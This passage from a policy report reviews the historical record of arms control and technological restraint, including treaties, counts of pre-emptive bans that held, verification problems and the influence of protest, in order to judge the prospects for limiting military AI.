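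This treaty clearly followed the first use of the technology, but whether anyone had demonstrated harm by then is less clear. American intelligence thought the cloud seeding might have increased rainfall in some places. Nobody could show how much rain would have fallen anyway, let alone trace an injury to the seeding. The same uncertainty made the weapon easy to give up. No party has formally accused another of breaking the treaty, and there is little sign that any army has wanted to break it.

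### What stopped and what continued

| Agreement | Harm or use before it | What it limited | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol (1925), ban on germ warfare | Sabotage against animals | First use, for states that ratified | Development and stockpiling; Japan's attacks |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Japanese attacks in China | Open weapons programmes | The secret Soviet programme; defensive research |
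| 1963 test ban | Castle Bravo and other fallout | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Underground tests; French and Chinese atmospheric tests |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | The spread of bombs to new countries, to a disputed extent | The five recognized arsenals; programmes outside the treaty |
| Environmental Modification Convention (1976) | Cloud seeding in Laos and Vietnam | Large-scale hostile use | Smaller effects; peaceful use |
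| Comprehensive test ban (1996) | Five decades of tests | Nearly all known tests | Work without explosions; perhaps some very small tests |

The Biological Weapons Convention had the strictest terms, because it outlawed the weapons themselves, and it also had the worst known violation. The original parties to the much less strict 1963 treaty obeyed it, but their weapons programmes hardly slowed. The United States and the Soviet Union used underground tests to help design new generations of warheads, and the number of warheads in the world kept rising until 1986.

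## How often restraint came first

To calculate a rate from these histories, a researcher needs a list of cases chosen by a consistent rule. Several such lists exist, but their rules differ so much that restraint came before harm in every case on one list and in no case on another.

### What the existing lists can measure

Scharre and Lamberth compiled the most useful list because theirs includes failures. Their table of arms control attempts has 44 rows, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. They list a known outcome for 41. By a simple count, they rate 26 of the 41 (63%) as successful or mostly successful, six as failures, and nine as mixed, short-lived or collapsed.

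That 63% is a success rate among attempts at arms control. Scharre and Lamberth call arms control "the exception rather than the rule" because states never try to limit most of the weapons they compete over. Their table includes the failed submarine ban but omits many other attempts that ended without an agreement, such as the Baruch Plan and the 1923 draft code on bombing.

At a two-day research event in April 2026, Wan, Tefera and colleagues analysed 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021, using a database at Uppsala University in Sweden (*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*). The data leave out proposals that governments rejected, so they can't show how often attempts at arms control succeed. They are more useful for studying how states check on one another.

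*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects and statistically analysed the 82 better ones. Only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, while treaties on security, the environment and human rights mostly did not.

This review included only treaties whose effects somebody had measured, usually by comparing countries or years with and without the treaty. That is nearly impossible for a weapon nobody has used, so the review probably provides little evidence about the earliest bans. The review is still a good reason not to assume that a treaty changed what governments did.

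Lists of restraint include no cases where restraint failed. Maas, posting online as MMMaas, describes about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed, restrained or abandoned a technology, and adds that many need much more analysis. Some are deliberate decisions about dangerous weapons. In his Verfassungsblog essay, he mentions radiological "death dust" and a ten-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller planned and nobody built. Others are hardly restraint in the ordinary sense. English investors avoided mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. People also wove cloth for five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle, which isn't restraint if nobody had thought of it.

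AI Impacts uses a stricter definition and has investigated only three cases: geoengineering, nuclear power, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines. It lists about a dozen other plausible cases. Neither list is enough to calculate a success rate.

### Missed warnings and false alarms

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) has the opposite bias. Its editors selected 14 hazards that governments were warned about but did not act on in time, so the rate of timely restraint is zero by design. The hazards include radiation, with injuries first reported in 1896, and asbestos, with a first credible warning in 1898. They also include CFCs, with a first warning in 1974, which campaigners for AI red lines count as a success because of the Montreal Protocol.

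The editors also asked industry for examples of precautions that had turned out to be unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable. For a later volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts for *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, and found 88 cases that someone had called a regulatory false alarm. They accepted a case only if a government had imposed a measure and scientists later had high confidence that the suspected risk did not exist. Four cases met both conditions: the 1976 swine flu programme in the United States, saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize. The swine flu programme caused some deaths.

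Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced, because they found only four among 88 cases (5%). This is weak evidence, since the 88 cases are complaints that critics chose to make, not a sample of warnings. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks. For another third, including the health effects of mobile phones, the evidence was still unsettled. If all of those proved harmless, the share of false alarms would rise to more than a third. Hansen and Tickner also excluded scares on which no government acted, such as the claim that the measles vaccine causes autism. That makes sense in a study of regulation, but it means the 5% doesn't measure how often warnings are wrong.

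This matters for counting restraint, because no harm follows a needless ban either.

### Thirteen attempts that came first

None of these researchers calculated how often restraint held when it came before the harm. Scharre and Lamberth's table can support a rough estimate, but this requires judging each row on timing and outcome. The judgements below are this report's own.

An attempt, whether a formal proposal or an agreement, counts as pre-emptive if it came before demonstrated harm, as defined earlier. A ban on putting weapons in a new place counts if nobody had yet put them there. A limit has held if states have broadly kept to it until now, whatever their reasons. The count excludes treaties that cap the number of weapons states already have in service, since the parties keep the weapon. Thirteen of the 44 rows qualify.

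| Attempt | Outcome | Main doubt about the coding |
|---|---|---|
| Exploding bullets, 1868 | Held | Some soldiers had already carried them; armies now use other small explosive rounds |
| Gas shells, 1899 | Failed | None |
| Explosives dropped from balloons, 1899 and 1907 | Failed | The ban lapsed or did not apply, so few states broke it |
| Submarines, 1899 | Failed | States never agreed to the ban |
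| Bombing undefended towns, 1907 | Failed | Attackers claimed that the towns had defences |
| Weapons in Antarctica, 1959 | Held | Armies had little reason to put them there |
| Weapons of mass destruction in orbit, 1967 | Held | Russia may be planning to break the ban |
| Weapons on the Moon, 1967 | Held | Nobody had yet landed there |
| Nuclear weapons on the seabed, 1971 | Held | Submarines did the job better |
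| Anti-satellite weapons, 1970s and 1980s | Held | Both superpowers built them, and four states have destroyed satellites of their own |
| Neutron bombs, 1970s | Held | The United States produced them but never used them |
| Fragments that X-rays cannot detect, 1980 | Held | No major army wanted them |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Held | Lasers may have injured soldiers in the 1980s |

Five other rows were close enough to need a ruling:

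- Nuclear-free zones: excluded, because nuclear weapons had already exploded in Africa and the South Pacific when states declared zones there.
- The 1972 treaty on missile defences: excluded, because it limited how many interceptors the superpowers could deploy.
- The 1907 rules for submarines: excluded, because delegates left submarines under the ordinary law for warships.
- The 1976 ban on environmental warfare: borderline. American aircraft had already seeded clouds over Laos and Vietnam, but nobody could trace any harm to it.
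- The ban on germ warfare in the 1925 Geneva Protocol: borderline. It followed attacks on animals but preceded Japan's attacks on people, which make it a failure.

The main count leaves out the two borderline rows because states had already used these methods in war. Applied strictly, that reason would also exclude exploding bullets and perhaps blinding lasers. The results below therefore include one count with the borderline rows added and another with these two weapons removed.

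### From nine in thirteen to one in five

Nine of the thirteen attempts held, which is 69%. With so few cases, a simple percentage can be misleading: if there had been one attempt and it had held, the success rate would be 100%. Statisticians often correct for this by adding half a success and half a failure. If *k* attempts out of *n* held, the estimate is:

(k + 0.5) / (n + 1)

One success in one attempt then gives 0.75 instead of 1, and the thirteen attempts give 9.5/14, or 0.68. The same method, which uses the Jeffreys prior, also gives an interval that contains the true rate with 95% probability, provided the cases are independent and similar.

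| Attempts counted | Held | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All thirteen | 9 of 13 | 0.68 | 0.42–0.89 |
| The thirteen, plus environmental and germ warfare | 10 of 15 | 0.66 | 0.42–0.86 |
| The thirteen, plus five attempts at restraint in science | 11 of 18 | 0.61 | 0.38–0.81 |
| The thirteen, without Antarctica, orbit, the Moon and the seabed | 5 of 9 | 0.55 | 0.25–0.83 |
| Also without anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs | 3 of 7 | 0.44 | 0.14–0.77 |
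| Also without exploding bullets and blinding lasers | 1 of 5 | 0.25 | 0.02–0.63 |

Scharre and Lamberth's table covers only limits on weapons, so the third line adds five cases from science. The pause on recombinant DNA held, and so far nobody has deployed solar geoengineering. Secrecy about fission, the Franck Report and the consensus against starting pregnancies with edited embryos all failed. The line leaves out mirror life because nobody can build it yet. The five cases are well-known ones, not a systematic sample, so the line shows only that adding them makes little difference.

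Removing cases makes much more difference. There is a good argument for leaving out the four empty places, since the treaties on them let states keep the same weapons elsewhere. The two tacit cases are doubtful because researchers have to infer a mutual decision from states' restraint. Removing both groups leaves seven attempts to explicitly ban a weapon or a way of using it, of which three held. The resulting estimate of 44% is probably the most relevant for someone who wants to negotiate such a ban today, but its interval runs from 14% to 77%.

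The ban on undetectable fragments is the only success left in the last line. Five cases are too few to show that explicit bans usually fail, but they show how much the higher estimates depend on generously counting the bans on exploding bullets and lasers as successes.

### Cases that rise and fall together

The intervals are also too narrow, because many of the cases are not independent. Three of the four failures came from the same conference in 1899 and the fourth from its successor in 1907, and the First World War exposed the weakness of all four. Without that war, some of the limits might have lasted much longer. Among the successes, the bans on weapons in orbit and on the Moon belong to a single treaty, and the same two superpowers dominated the talks on all four empty places.

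If the four Hague failures count as one case and the four empty places as another, six of seven attempts held, and the estimate rises to 0.81, with an interval from 0.50 to 0.98. This grouping is no more correct than counting the cases separately. It raises the estimate because the failures are even more closely connected than the successes.

The result also depends on the date of the count. In 1913, a researcher using the same rules would have counted three of five bans as holding: those on exploding bullets, gas shells and bombing undefended towns. The submarine ban had failed, and most great powers had stayed out of the renewed balloon ban. By 1918, with no new agreements negotiated, the count had fallen to one of five.

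Today's successes could change in the same way. If Russia put a nuclear weapon in orbit, the main count would fall from nine to eight of thirteen and the estimate from 0.68 to 0.61. Scharre and Lamberth describe restraint on anti-satellite weapons as threatened now that more than two great powers have them.

### Large civilian use and high military value

Most of the successes involved weapons with few civilian counterparts or little effect on who won a war, which limits how far they apply to AI. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that AI has extreme value in both the military and the civilian economy, so the two incentives reinforce each other. Chemical and biological weapons were unreliable and hard to control, and the economic incentive to develop nuclear weapons was weak. The paper overstates the contrast when it calls the value of nuclear weapons purely military, since the same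 technology produces electricity, but the contrast is broadly right.

Of the thirteen attempts, those most like AI are the ones where civilians widely use the underlying technology and armed forces have good reason to expect the weapon to influence the outcome of wars. Submarines fail the first condition, blinding lasers fail the second, and exploding bullets, neutron bombs and undetectable fragments each fail at least one. The treaties on uninhabited places mostly banned deployments that offered little military advantage.

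Only the two limits on bombing from the air clearly qualify, and only if civilian aviation after 1907 counts. Both failed, and for zero successes in two cases the formula gives 0.17, with an interval from 0 to 0.67. Even this estimate treats the two limits as separate cases, although they covered nearly the same weapon and failed in the same war.

Two more cases might qualify. Chlorine was an ordinary industrial chemical, and German commanders expected a lot from gas in 1915. Satellites and rockets have many civilian uses now but had fewer in the 1980s, when the superpowers held back from anti-satellite weapons. Adding both cases gives one success in four attempts and an estimated success rate of 0.30, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.72.

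Any historical success rate for technologies like AI is therefore based on two to four cases, or on cases that differ from AI in at least one of these respects. The small number also means that states have rarely tried to restrain this sort of technology in advance.

### Attempts or technologies?

A high success rate among attempts can go with a low rate among technologies. The two are connected:

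share of technologies restrained = share with an attempt × share of those where it held

Vaynman and Volpe's study of arms control provides a list for estimating the second rate. The list contains 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms since about 1760, from artillery and aircraft to drones and cyber weapons.

Again by this report's own judgement, the thirteen attempts involve nine of the technologies on this list: firearms, conventional explosives, lasers, nuclear technology, space, chemicals, airships, aircraft and submarines. At least one limit held for each of the first five. The Antarctic Treaty doesn't match any single technology because it covers all military activity in Antarctica.

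9/24 × 5/9 = 5/24 ≈ 0.21

States pre-emptively limited about a fifth of these technologies in a way that lasted. That figure is generous, because it counts firearms as restrained based on limits on one kind of bullet. States did not restrain any of the 24 technologies as a whole before it did any harm.

But zero was almost guaranteed, because Vaynman and Volpe included a weapon only if states had put it into operational use. The list could not include a technology that states gave up completely before deploying it. Another of their methods has the opposite effect. They read every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010 to make sure that their categories covered everything states had limited. No similar archive exists for weapons that nobody tried to limit, so the list is more likely to have missed some of those.

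Vaynman and Volpe also excluded technologies that are not weapons in themselves, and give twelve examples, including semiconductors, electricity, railways and high-performance computers. States have neither limited most of these by international agreement nor seriously considered doing so. Adding all twelve to the list would lower the rate from five in 24 to five in 36, or 14%. They advise against including them, because states gained little from mutual restraint and competition could benefit both sides.

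Their objection suggests that a better denominator would be technologies that experts credibly warned could cause serious harm. A list of these would leave out electricity but include weapons that states abandoned before deploying them. It would also need to include technologies for which the warnings proved wrong. The European Environment Agency collected expert warnings about health and environmental hazards, but only those that governments had ignored. No one has compiled a complete list for weapons or dangerous research, so the share of warnings that led to restraint in time is unknown.

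### How long restraint lasts

An attempt that held for decades can still fail, and the treaties that limited the largest arsenals have a poor record. Scharre and Lamberth's table includes four limits on the number of weapons states kept: the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, the treaty on missile defences, the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, and the series of agreements on American and Russian nuclear missiles and warheads. All four have now ended or collapsed, including the last, which they still rated a success in 2022.

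The naval limits lasted 14 years, until Japan refused to renew them. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 because it was worried about missiles from North Korea and Iran. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles, ended in 2019 after Russia violated it. The United States and Russia had also complained that the treaty left China free to build the same missiles. New START, the last agreement on the size of the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes the expiry but calls nuclear arms control a "satisfactory template" for AI.

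Wan and colleagues place these endings in a longer decline of verification. They divide agreements into four groups according to how anyone checks compliance:

- An independent body inspects what states are doing.
- States report on themselves, but nobody verifies the reports.
- States can raise concerns with one another.
- There is no oversight at all.

The largest group of the 128 agreements, nearly 40%, has no oversight. (A heading in the article applies this figure to "all regulated weapons", but it is a share of agreements.) States concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s, and two in the 2010s, including New START.

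Wan and colleagues think that states built inspection systems when rivals had a lot to lose from hidden cheating and enough trust to let each other's inspectors in. That fits the end of the Cold War. They also suggest that a lack of oversight makes an agreement fragile, but this is less clear. The ban on blinding lasers has held for about three decades without inspectors, whereas the INF Treaty collapsed despite having some of the most intrusive inspections ever agreed. States probably demand inspections mainly for the weapons they care about most, and they also have the strongest reasons to break or leave agreements on those weapons.

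Inspectors can also discover a violation without being able to do anything about it. Hoffman and colleagues found that enforcement was the only design feature that might make treaties outside trade and finance more effective. A complaint procedure or a visit from inspectors counts as enforcement only if a violator then faces consequences.

Bans on whole weapons have lasted better than limits on numbers, but some are still young. The treaty on missile defences ended after 30 years and the INF Treaty after 32. The ban on blinding lasers is about 31 years old, so it has not yet clearly outlasted treaties that once looked secure. The landmine ban, signed in 1997, came under pressure sooner. In 2014, the year Russia annexed Crimea, Finland and Ukraine were already suggesting that they might leave it. Scharre and Lamberth think many governments felt after the Cold War that they were giving up a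 weapon they no longer used, but that landmines look more relevant to a country that fears invasion.

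## What the successes had in common

Researchers who compare attempts at arms control agree that states rarely give up a weapon that offers something no other weapon does. They disagree about what else matters. Some emphasize how clear a rule is and how many countries have to accept it, and others emphasize how easily inspectors can tell a weapon from a civilian product. For civilian technologies, researchers give more credit to scientists, protesters and regulators.

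### Usefulness and horror

Scharre and Lamberth argue that arms control works best when it is both desirable and feasible. Desirability depends on a weapon's military value, weighed against its "perceived horribleness". People may find a weapon horrible because of the injuries it causes, because it kills civilians as readily as soldiers, or because it could upset the political order or start a war.

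States usually keep a weapon of great military value even if it causes great suffering. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than gas, but the countries that have them keep them because nothing else is as powerful. Most countries have given up gas, even though the mere threat of it forces an enemy to fight in masks, which make it harder to breathe, see and aim. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that, for most states, this advantage does not outweigh the suffering gas causes and the risk that the enemy will respond in kind.

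Horror at a weapon explains less on its own. Police may use expanding bullets and fire tear gas at crowds, but international rules forbid armies to use either against enemy soldiers. Scharre and Lamberth attribute such inconsistencies to path dependence, meaning that new bans build on old ones. The modern bans on gas and germs, for example, follow prohibitions on poison that go back to ancient times. People's horror at a weapon may therefore be a result of earlier bans as well as a cause of later ones.

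The effect of retaliation is easier to observe. In the First World War, Germany withdrew a saw-toothed bayonet, which no treaty banned, after reports that British and French troops would torture and kill any German soldier caught with one. By contrast, the Syrian government used gas against its own people, who could not respond in kind.

Two legal scholars have made longer lists of the factors that matter. Watts's list, in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (2015), covers every kind of regulation, while Crootof's covers only bans. Scharre and Lamberth summarize both lists as follows.

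| Feature of the weapon or rule | Watts: six criteria | Crootof: eight factors |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon is effective | States resist limits | States resist a ban |
| Only this weapon can do the job | Part of effectiveness | States resist a ban |
| The weapon is new | Mixed record | – |
| Armies already use it widely | States resist limits | – |
| Type of injury | States resist limits if military medicine can treat the wounds | A ban is likelier if the suffering is unnecessary |
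| The weapon can't be aimed only at soldiers | – | A ban is likelier |
| The weapon threatens the existing balance of power | Powerful states try to limit it but rarely succeed | – |
| Public campaigns | Make limits likelier | Help, but are "far from decisive" |
| The ban is narrow and clear | – | Helps |
| An earlier treaty covers the weapon | – | Helps, unless the weapon has become more useful |
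| Which states join, and how many | – | Affects success |

Both scholars treat effectiveness as arguably the most important factor. Some of the other factors poorly explain the outcomes of the thirteen attempts made before harm occurred. Nine of those limits held and four failed, but novelty can't explain the difference because nearly all of them concerned a new weapon or a new place to put one. Wide deployment is a better explanation, since most of the great powers abandoned the balloon ban once they became interested in aircraft.

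A state may also resist limits on a weapon because it does not yet know how useful the weapon will be. *Autonomous weapons* (Watts, 2016) argued that states were unlikely to agree soon to meaningful rules on weapons that select their own targets, mainly because of this uncertainty.

### Rules that armies can follow

Scharre and Lamberth argue that the feasibility of arms control depends on four things: a clear line between what is allowed and what is banned, the practical ability of states to comply, a way to check whether others are complying, and a manageable number of countries that must agree.

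A prohibition can look clearer than it is. The treaties against anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions forbid their use "under any circumstances", but put the exceptions in the definitions. A cluster munition is a bomb or shell that scatters smaller explosives. The ban exempts one that carries fewer than ten of them, as long as each weighs more than four kilograms, seeks out a single target, and has mechanisms to destroy and deactivate itself. Australia made sure the definition let it keep an artillery shell of this kind. Scharre and Lamberth think the simple wording still strengthens the ban, because it stigmatizes the whole category.

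A 1980 agreement let armies keep landmines but required them to protect civilians, for instance by marking minefields near towns. Many armies ignored the rules, and by the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries. The 1997 ban achieved more, and its members have since removed or destroyed over 53 million anti-personnel mines.

The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine ban, which is why some lawyers prefer regulation. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a comment in the Yale Law Journal, draws on a 1996 revision of the landmine rules to argue that these three countries are more likely to comply with regulation than with a ban. The history of mines partly supports both approaches. The ban changed what its members did, but it did not stop Russia from laying at least seven types of anti-personnel mine in Ukraine in 2022. Regulation can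 attract the countries that matter most, though it achieves little if they ignore it.

A ban can succeed without inspectors. The 1899 ban on expanding bullets and the 1925 ban on the use of gas have none, and Scharre and Lamberth rate both as largely successful. Lena Trabucco, of the University of Copenhagen's Centre for Military Studies, thinks instead that the rules on expanding bullets show how fragile the law is when enforcement is weak. She sees the Chemical Weapons Convention as proof of what strong institutions add. However, the 1899 ban covers only use in war, which leaves evidence in the wounds, while the convention also bans stockpiles, which a government could hide in a warehouse.

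Scharre and Lamberth also find that an agreement's legal status has "little to no bearing" on whether it works. Of the 44 attempts they list, six failed, and five of those were legally binding. Six other attempts had no legal force, including the restraint on anti-satellite weapons and the withdrawal of the German bayonet, and none of these failed. This comparison is biased in favor of informal restraint, because a broken treaty leaves a text that historians can compare with what states did, while an unspoken understanding that collapses within months may leave no record. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that legal force did not make states obey in a major war and that restraint sometimes lasted without it.

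### What inspectors need to see, and what else they would see

Inspections can expose military equipment that a treaty doesn't cover. During the talks on the Seabed Treaty, the Soviet Union wanted every installation on the ocean floor open to inspection. The United States refused, partly because inspectors would have gained access to its non-nuclear military equipment. It argued that a nuclear installation would be too large to hide, and the two sides settled for observation from outside.

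Vaynman and Volpe built a theory around this conflict between detecting violations and disclosing secrets. They describe each technology by two properties.

The first is distinguishability, or how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on:

- physical features such as size and shape;
- whether military and civilian versions go through the same development and production;
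- where and how each is deployed;
- how quickly someone could convert one into the other.

Inspectors have to look more closely when a technology's military and civilian uses are harder to tell apart. A warship has guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks, but a microbe in a vaccine laboratory may be identical to one in a weapons plant.

The second property is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Technologies with many uses and a low cost per unit tend to be highly integrated. The more integrated a technology is, the more an inspection reveals. An inspector checking that a drone factory isn't making armed drones may also learn how the company designs its power systems, how many military drones the country could build in a war, and which buildings to bomb first. A visit to a nuclear power station reveals much less about the rest of a country's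 forces.

Vaynman and Volpe wrote a case study of each of 24 technologies and rated both properties as high or low. Biotechnology, drones, firearms, rockets and space technology appear twice because their ratings changed over time, which makes 29 episodes. For each episode, they asked whether states had agreed on limits and whether negotiators had struggled with detection or disclosure. The final column below is a count of their results.

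| Technology | Main problem | What the theory predicts | Episodes with an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | Little difficulty | Best prospects | 2 of 2 |
| Easy to distinguish, many uses | Inspectors would learn too much | Limits with no inspections or restricted ones | 16 of 16, though victors imposed three on defeated countries |
| Hard to distinguish, few uses | Cheating is hard to detect | Close inspection of a narrow activity | 3 of 6 |
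| Hard to distinguish, many uses | Both problems at once | A "dead zone" where agreements fail | 1 of 5 |

The one agreement in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union secretly violated. The other four episodes there are motor vehicles, cyber weapons, modern drones, and space technology since 1970.

Most of the successes involved technologies whose military and civilian uses were easy to tell apart. States agreed on some limit in all 18 of those episodes, but in only 4 of the 11 where the uses were hard to tell apart. Integration made much less difference. Within the group of 11, states agreed in three of six episodes at one level of integration and one of five at the other, a gap that could easily be chance.

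Integration better explains how states checked on one another. Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, since the same plant can make fuel for a power station or for a bomb. But nuclear technology has few uses, so governments accepted intrusive inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but they did not mention any wider danger to national security.

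Warships are easy to recognize and have many uses, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 relied on each country's own intelligence. When governments limited tanks and combat aircraft in Europe in 1990, they allowed inspections but restricted when and where inspectors could go. Chemical weapons fall in between, because few military units use them but the civilian chemical industry is enormous. Companies pressed for limits on inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention to protect their trade secrets.

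The study is weakened because Vaynman and Volpe rated the technologies themselves and deliberately did not test the effect of the number of countries or other political factors. They also count an agreement whether or not anyone obeyed it. Submarines and aircraft appear among the cases with agreements, although armed forces broke the most important rules on both. Everyone could see those violations, so better detection would not have saved the rules. The theory is about whether states can agree on a limit and check it, not whether they will keep it in a war.

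A banned weapon is sometimes harder to distinguish from a legal military device than from civilian technology. Vaynman and Volpe rate laser weapons as easy to distinguish from civilian lasers, but under the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, it is hard to tell an illegal blinding weapon from a legal military dazzler.

### Why missiles got limits and satellites did not

Two technologies changed category during the Cold War, which allows a comparison between periods with the same two rivals.

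In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. American analysts had already located the main Soviet space launch sites from satellite photographs and other intelligence. But the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch facilities as the military, so the United States asked for extensive inspections of both missile and space sites. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed.

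Over the next few years, space launchers and long-range missiles became less alike. Space launchers became larger, kept using liquid fuel, and took off from well-known sites with a lot of equipment. From the late 1960s, armies moved their long-range missiles into underground silos. By 1971, American analysts could easily tell the two apart. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the superpowers agreed on limits in 1972 and 1979.

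Reconnaissance satellites had also improved, and the Soviet Union had caught up in missiles. A freeze in 1964 would have preserved an American lead, which gave Soviet leaders a separate reason to refuse. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the 1971 intelligence assessment attributed the new clarity to differences between the rockets, not to better cameras. The assessment is good evidence of how the detection problem disappeared, but it can't show that the Soviet Union would have accepted a freeze in 1964 if the rockets had looked different.

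Space technology became harder to control over time. In 1966 American analysts thought it would be "extremely difficult" to hide bombs in orbit, so the United States accepted the Outer Space Treaty without inspections. During the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union developed spacecraft that could manoeuvre and dock with others. A craft that can repair a satellite can also sabotage it. Armed forces and businesses also came to depend on satellites for many more purposes.

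Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which the United States regarded as civilian. American officials, in turn, suspected that Soviet spacecraft could be used as anti-satellite weapons. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify, because some systems built for other missions could also attack satellites, and that inspections might disclose too much about American satellites.

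Hostility between the superpowers does not fully explain these failures. The two countries signed a missile agreement in June 1979, while the first round of anti-satellite talks was making little progress, and another in 1987 as the last round began. The comparison is imperfect because a government that wanted to keep its anti-satellite options open could use verification as an excuse.

Scharre and Lamberth nevertheless count anti-satellite weapons as a success, since both superpowers held back without a treaty. The two findings are compatible because neither country could verify what a rival's spacecraft could do, but either could see a satellite being destroyed. Restraint from destroying satellites could therefore last without inspectors, even though a ban on the capability was not feasible.

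### Scientists, protesters and regulators

In some civilian cases, a country's own institutions hold a technology back, a type of restraint that the arms control studies mostly leave out.

AI Impacts has studied geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa 2023) reports that trials that deliberately infected volunteers might have brought COVID-19 vaccines into use more than a month earlier and saved many thousands of lives. But nobody ran such a trial for COVID-19 until regulators had approved several vaccines by ordinary methods.

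Korzekwa thinks social norms are strongest when regulators enforce them. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission would have risked going out of business, not just a fine. Regulators have reason to be cautious because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something good.

Scientists have the most influence early, when a field is small and outsiders rely on its leading figures. This fits both the recombinant DNA pause and geoengineering, where a single article by Paul Crutzen weakened a taboo on research.

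Restraint can also reinforce itself. Until about 1970, nuclear plants became cheaper as companies built more of them. Then public opposition and stricter rules slowed construction, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build plants cheaply and safely. Korzekwa estimates that American safety oversight raised construction costs tenfold. High costs then discouraged new plants even where the law allowed them.

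He warns that he wrote the piece more confidently than he felt, that parts of it are very speculative, and that most of the figures in one comparison "were not carefully researched".

Harrison gives protesters a larger role. His best example is genetically modified crops in Europe. Between 1996 and 1999, public opinion turned sharply against them, and European governments in effect stopped approving new ones. Biotechnology companies had the money to fight back, and spent more than $140 million on lobbying in the United States alone between 1998 and 2003. Harrison estimates that protests raised the probability of the halt by 30 to 50 percentage points.

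In Germany, a 2010 decision to keep nuclear plants open longer was expected to bring energy companies about €73 billion in extra profit. The government reversed it after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, mass protests, and electoral pressure from the Green party. Germany closed its last plants in April 2023, even though Russia's invasion of Ukraine had driven up energy prices. Harrison estimates that protest contributed 10 to 30 points.

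He concludes that dramatic events help protesters, even when they are not disasters caused by the technology. The birth of Dolly the cloned sheep and an outbreak of mad cow disease both helped turn Europeans against GM crops, although neither was related to the crops. He also finds that experts inside government and protesters outside it help each other.

Harrison's research was brief, and his choice of cases makes his findings more uncertain. He set aside cases without significant protest and included no movement that clearly failed, so his selection can't show how often protests work. Most of his civilian examples involve one country or region that could hold back alone. Germany, for example, could close its nuclear reactors without becoming easier to invade, even though France kept its own.

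Harrison's military examples are more relevant to rivalry. Sweden, for instance, was able to build nuclear weapons by the late 1950s but abandoned its programme in 1968. Harrison credits protest with only 1 to 15 points in that case. Swedish leaders thought a small arsenal would deter little, might draw the country into a war, and would take money from the welfare state. This looks like another case of a government giving up a weapon it did not value highly.

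### Sixteen cases compared

The table below compares attempts from the earlier histories. Its entries are judgements made in hindsight, and several are debatable. Military value means the advantage governments expected, including any they came to expect later.

| Attempt | Military value | Substitutes | Essential actors | Clear line | Verification | Organised advocates | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
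| Exploding bullets, 1868 | Low | Yes | Several states | Yes | Use visible in war | No | Held |
| Gas shells, 1899 | High by 1915 | Few | Several states | No | Use visible in war | Little | Failed |
| Bombing from the air, 1899 and 1907 | High by 1914 | Few | Several states | Partly | Use visible in war | Little | Failed |
| Submarine ban, 1899 | High for weaker navies | Few | Several states | Yes | Hard to hide a fleet | Little | Failed |
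| Fission secrecy, 1939 | High | No | A few laboratories | Yes | Publication visible | A few scientists | Failed |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Very high | No | Two states | Yes | Inspectors proposed | Yes | Failed |
| Weapons in four empty places, 1959–71 | Low | Yes | Mainly two states | Yes | Varied | Little | Held |
| Open-air nuclear tests, 1963 | Medium | Yes, underground tests | Three states | Yes | Visible from a distance | Yes | Held among the original parties |
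| Biological weapons, 1972 | Disputed | For nuclear powers | Many states | No | None | Some scientists | Failed in the Soviet Union |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Not at issue | Yes, weakened bacteria | A few dozen laboratories | Yes | Mostly trust | Yes | Held |
| Anti-satellite weapons, 1970s and 1980s | Medium | Partial | Two states | For attacks and tests | Attacks visible | Some | Held |
| Neutron bombs, 1970s | Medium | Yes | Two states | Yes | Weak | Yes | Held |
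| Undetectable fragments, 1980 | Very low | Yes | Many states | Yes | None | Little | Held |
| CFCs, 1987 | None | Soon | A few producers | Yes | Air samples | Yes | Held, with breaches |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Low | Yes | Several states | Mostly | None | Yes | Held |
| Embryo editing, 2015 | None | Usually | Many laboratories | Yes | None | Yes | Failed at least once |

Military value best distinguishes the successes from the failures. All five attempts to restrain something of high military value failed, while nine of the other eleven attempts succeeded. The availability of substitutes divides the cases almost identically, but this is hardly a second finding. Military value is the advantage a weapon gives that other weapons do not, so a weapon with good substitutes has low military value by definition. Substitutes are a separate explanation mainly in civilian cases, where weakened bacteria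 and new refrigerants let people keep most of the benefits.

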